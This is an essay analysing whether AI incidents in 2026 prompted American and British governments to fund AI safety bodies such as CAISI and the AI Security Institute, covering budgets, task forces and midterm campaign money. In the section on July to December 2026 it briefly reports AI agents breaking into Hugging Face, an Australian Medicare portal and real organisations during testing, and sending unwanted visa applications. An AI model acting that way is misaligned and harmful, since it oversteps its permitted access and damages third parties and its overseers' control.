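The American record up to June 2026 mostly supports the prediction that budgets would be small. CAISI had about $15 million, and even its supporters in the administration had not made it a priority. In January, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). In April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work.

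But even without a disaster, the president's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million (or $27 million, according to IFP), while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%. IFP says officials prepared the request before Mythos. The proposed increase counts against the idea that governments act only after harm, but it is only a request, and $28 million would pay for little more than IFP's limited version.

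Mythos was an early test of whether a scare could prompt governments to prepare as a disaster would. IFP describes the American government as largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. Officials hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost staff to cuts and did not receive initial access to the model. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Britain's AISI as the only non-American body with early access.

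CISA's acting director then told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. Even at $150,000 each, they would cost $45 million a year, well over twice the increase requested for CAISI. This resembles the predicted preference for response over preparedness, but it is weak evidence because the new staff would partly replace those who had left, and defending power grids before an attack is also preparedness.

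Politicians also proposed much larger sums for testing. In June, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) included a section on CAISI that, according to Transformer, would authorise $100 million. The bill stalled over a separate provision that would override state laws. Even if it had passed, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

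A larger budget may not give CAISI more influence over government decisions. CAISI reportedly tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department blocked access to it, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Tests of these predictions should therefore track both spending and whether officials act on the findings.

### Britain without a disaster

Britain is the best counter-example. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government set up a task force to study advanced AI. The next month he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and persuaded them to let officials test models before release. In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety and turned the task force into a permanent institute. No AI disaster had occurred anywhere, but the institute had £100 million of public money, roughly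 ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

This shows that a government can build useful capacity because of warnings alone. The United States founded its own institute at the same time and the EU followed in 2024, but Britain invested far more. The case also suggests that an impressive new product can attract attention, as harm can. Disasters still had some influence, since officials modelled the task force on the unit that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

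Sceptics can reply that the institute depended on a few interested leaders. TIME calls Sunak its "chief political cheerleader", and there is little sign that voters demanded it. A programme that starts this way may be easy for the next prime minister to neglect. The American institute's name, mission and leadership all changed after a change of president, which supports this view.

Britain's institute has proved more durable than that reply suggests. The Labour government kept it after Sunak's heavy defeat in 2024 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. In October 2025 the government allocated it £240 million in a spending settlement running to 2029–30, according to DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The multi-year settlement protects it from annual funding disputes much better than CAISI's loan does.

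If the sum is spread evenly over four years, it comes to £60 million a year, slightly below the £66 million that AISI reports, and inflation will reduce its value further. The same settlement raises the yearly budget of ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research, from £220 million to £400 million. AISI may receive money from elsewhere, so these figures do not prove that its budget was cut, but the government was not expanding it as quickly as other research it valued.

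AISI's ties to senior politicians remain close. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. When Andy Burnham's new government disbanded AISI's parent department in 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum, according to Computer Weekly. The next spending settlement will be a better test of whether AISI depends on a few leaders. If the disaster theory is right, its budget is unlikely to hold up under ministers with no personal interest in AI safety unless a serious incident reminds them of it.

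## July to December 2026: What governments did after the AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model in training had entered an Australian government Medicare portal for health statistics, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. On 22 October governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use.

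None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, so they were closer to warnings than to disasters. They still fit most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but that definition also requires officials and the public to learn of the event at about the same time. An AI company may know of an incident months before anyone else. Anthropic's agents sent the visa applications between May and August, and the story was still new in October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Unless the law requires companies to report incidents, they can often decide whether and when a warning becomes public.

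### Responses by December 2026

The table lists what governments did between July and the start of December. "Earlier" marks decisions already under way when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

| | Money and staff voted | Binding rules | Investigations | Voluntary statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal government** | No increase for the AI testing centre | None; compulsory incident reports under study | Federal Trade Commission inquiry (earlier); Super Intelligence Force review; Justice Department task force | White House accord of 29 September; incident channel with China |
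| **US states** | | California's September laws (mostly earlier); Illinois's law of 6 July (earlier) | | |
| **Britain** | £120 million for the AI Security Institute; £40 million for a unit on rogue agents; about £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence | None in the Budget | The new unit will investigate future incidents | |
| **European Union** | No new sum reported | Enforcement powers from 2 August (earlier) | | |
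| **Australia** | Safety institute announced in 2025 (earlier) | | | |

Much of what looks like a response to the incidents therefore only coincided with them. Illinois enacted its AI law days before the Hugging Face breach. The EU gained the power to demand access to models and fine companies on 2 August, a date the AI Act had set two years earlier. California's legislature normally stops accepting new bills in February, so the state's September laws had probably been introduced well before the summer, although members could still amend them in August.

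The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had also begun an inquiry into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Axios reported. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In Congress, the House Science Committee approved a bill on 25 June to give the US testing centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The incidents may have made all of these efforts more urgent, but they cannot have started them.

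### New American bodies without new money

The first large federal response was a voluntary accord on safety principles, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but by November his administration had not said how it would check the companies' compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A few days before the accord, after Trump met President Xi, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.

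On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. (His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Trump said it would consult religious organisations and consumer groups as well as companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

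The Force's most important question is whether to make AI companies report incidents. Its charter proposes studying a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton favours clear responsibility and said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His statement does not make that the law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has written AI safety bills, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

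At its first meeting the Force set up committees on incident reporting and response, on protecting essential systems, and on law enforcement. It also gave a study of AI risks to the president's science advisers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who exploit American AI. That danger is real, but in the summer's incidents the companies' own models did the damage during development.

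Meanwhile, CAISI, the American testing centre and the body with the most relevant skills, did not grow. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its allocation stayed at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of its parent institute was still filling in by November. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften inconvenient findings. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money, but no money had followed.

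Congress's calendar explains part of this. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels. Stopgaps leave little room for growth, even in programmes that everyone supports, so Congress had still not approved the increase the president had requested for CAISI before the incidents.

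The spending bills still pending under the stopgap showed little sign of a large increase for CAISI. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and mentions no separate sum for the centre. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives, though more than a third of that was for projects individual members had chosen. The committee could still give CAISI a large increase within the smaller total, since even IFP's largest proposed budget, $84 million, would be less than 8% of $1.1 billion.

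The calendar is only a partial excuse. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, about seven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and Congress often writes exceptions into such laws for urgent needs. After Hurricane Betsy, it authorised new levees for New Orleans within weeks, and the centre needed far less money than those levees. Industry opposition was probably not the only obstacle either, since OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

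### Britain's October Budget

Britain committed far more. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced £120 million for AISI on top of the £240 million it had received for the period to 2029–30. If the new money is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%, from £66 million to £106 million, or about 14 times that of its American counterpart.

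The rest of the package went to several kinds of preparedness. The last figure below comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The others come from *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The shares assume that techUK's total of £415 million doesn't include the last item.

| Purpose | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million | 36% |
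| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 26% |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in national computer systems | £70 million | 15% |
| First phase of a national "Cyber Shield" | £60 million | 13% |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | 9% |

The Agentic Security Unit is the clearest response to the summer's events, because its job is to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The biosecurity money is harder to attribute to those events, because nobody had reported a biological attack and officials had worried about AI and biology for years. The wider Budget documents also list £154 million for cyber defence, but this probably overlaps with the two cyber items in the table.

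OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biosecurity work with up to £200 million of model credits and access. This support is worth less than its stated value, because computer time costs a company less to provide than it charges customers. It also makes a public safety programme more dependent on companies whose models the government tests.

The PHP emergency cannot have prompted the package, since the Treasury announced it only two days after the websites went down. The earlier incidents could plausibly have influenced it. AFP's report on the money mentions the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches as background, and ministers spoke of AI risks growing as the technology spreads. But Britain might have spent some of this money without any incident. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents security mainly as a condition for economic growth, and techUK had asked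 for a larger AISI budget in its own submission.

### Campaign money in the midterm elections

The American elections of 3 November gave voters their first chance to respond to the incidents. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending of two networks of political groups on opposite sides of AI regulation. Public First, which supports stricter rules and whose funders include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which is industry-backed and favours lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million. Elon Musk spent $445 million on the elections, far more than either network.

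Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, often with hardly any record on AI, so its higher win rate does not show that voters preferred lighter regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups lost. This is hard to reconcile with 41 victories unless she counted only candidates whom the groups supported in the general election.

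Individual races are more informative, though they point in different directions.

- **New York, June.** Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. The vote came before the July breach, so it cannot show how voters reacted to the incidents.
- **Colorado.** Manny Rutinel, an author of the state's AI law, won a House seat after making that record central to his campaign.
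- **California.** Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's main AI safety law, also won a House seat with Public First's help. He ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win.
- **South Carolina.** Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. A group linked to Leading the Future had put more than $4 million into her campaign in the final weeks.

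In both New York and South Carolina, the candidate with more AI money lost, although only the New York contest was mainly about AI. The industry seems to have concluded that open support could hurt the candidates it favoured. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the groups changed tactics before the election as they faced a backlash from both parties. Both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general election contests.

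### Data centres and AI safety

The building of data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, was the most prominent AI issue in the general election. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* how Democrats campaigned on the issue and won in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. They include Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas.

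People who vote against a data centre near their homes may care about electricity bills, water or noise, and have no opinion about whether the government should test AI models for dangerous abilities. A data centre is also a large building that a candidate can promise to stop, while hardly any voter would notice if CAISI doubled its staff. Voters similarly notice a levee more than an evacuation plan.

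In an NBC exit poll that combined the two subjects, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. These results are hard to compare with Gallup's 2025 surveys, in which hardly anyone named technology as the country's main problem, because Gallup offered no list of answers, whereas the exit poll mentioned AI in the question. Many voters who would never have brought up AI themselves may still agree that it mattered to them.

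Voters can also say an issue mattered to them without having changed their vote because of it. If 55% of voters say AI weighed heavily on them and 60% of that group vote Democratic, while the other 45% of voters split evenly, AI would appear to have helped the Democrats. But the result would have been the same without the issue if people who dislike AI companies were already more likely to be Democrats.

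The size of the Democratic victory makes the effect even harder to find, because the party also gained ground in places where AI played no part in the campaign. It won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. A better test would compare how the vote changed from 2024 in districts with a planned data centre and in similar districts without one. To learn about safety in particular, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after the incidents to see who had changed their minds.

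Some members of Congress have nevertheless treated the result as a mandate. In November, members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members had joined by the end of the month. It plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system fails. Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports and to add audits when companies use AI to build better AI. She might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues also report that Democrats planned to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These plans depend on the Congress that meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto any bill it passes.

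### How the record compares with the predictions

The disaster theory predicted that governments would provide money after visible harm, mostly for response. In the United States, that money had not come. The new effort did focus more on response, since the Force's committees deal with incident reporting and law enforcement, and the new caucus plans to be ready for the next failure. But officials chose these priorities without funding them, so they are weak evidence of how Congress would divide a real budget.

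New money followed the incidents in Britain, as predicted, but the way it was divided contradicts the second half of the prediction. Only 9% of the package in the table went to a unit for responding to such incidents. Counting all the cyber defence money as protection against the kind of attack that had just happened raises the share only to 37%. Most of the money went to testing models and to biological threats, which the summer's incidents had not involved, so the government was not reacting only to the latest headlines.

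The record is also relevant to the idea that AI safety is poorly funded because few voters care. Public concern was high by November, yet the American centre still had $10 million. If high concern and low funding persisted together, that would be strong evidence against the idea, but Congress had less than a month between the election and the start of December, and the newly elected members had not taken their seats.

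### A real response or mostly statements

There is a good case that the warnings led governments to act. Within four months of the first breach, and without any known deaths, Britain had made hundreds of millions of pounds available, and the White House had moved from resisting AI rules to considering compulsory incident reports. Governments often act only after much worse harm, as Britain did when it built the Thames Barrier.

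The case that the incidents produced mostly statements is stronger for the United States. By December its main new commitments were an unenforceable accord, a group that had yet to report, and a dialogue with China. No new federal law required an AI company to do anything differently. The incidents may not have been the main cause of what the government did do, since the Associated Press dates a series of Trump's policy changes to the period after an Anthropic employee resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI.

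Britain already had a respected institute to fund, a Budget due in October and a government that could expect Parliament to approve it. The American centre had no permanent director and depended on a Congress that had not passed a single regular spending bill. The difference between the two countries therefore does not show that British voters care more. The incidents seem to have strengthened capacity most where it was already strong, which is discouraging for countries that hope to build it after a crisis.

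### Why five months is too short

Even the British increase is still only a plan. AISI has to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more, and a later government could cut the money before the institute has spent it. In the United States, the Force's recommendations are due in February, and Congress has not written a full budget since the incidents.

Earlier crises show that a government's response in the first months can be misleading. American public health grants had risen five months after the anthrax letters, but a long decline followed. Congress quickly authorised levees after Hurricane Betsy, but they were still unfinished when Katrina struck.

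The prediction that funding will fade therefore cannot be tested until about 2031, and further incidents could complicate the test by renewing attention. Useful earlier signs include whether the fiscal 2027 and 2028 budgets raise CAISI's regular funding instead of giving it another temporary loan, and whether AISI's yearly spending rises faster than inflation once the £120 million begins to arrive. If companies also have to report incidents by law, governments will at least keep receiving warnings after the public stops paying attention.
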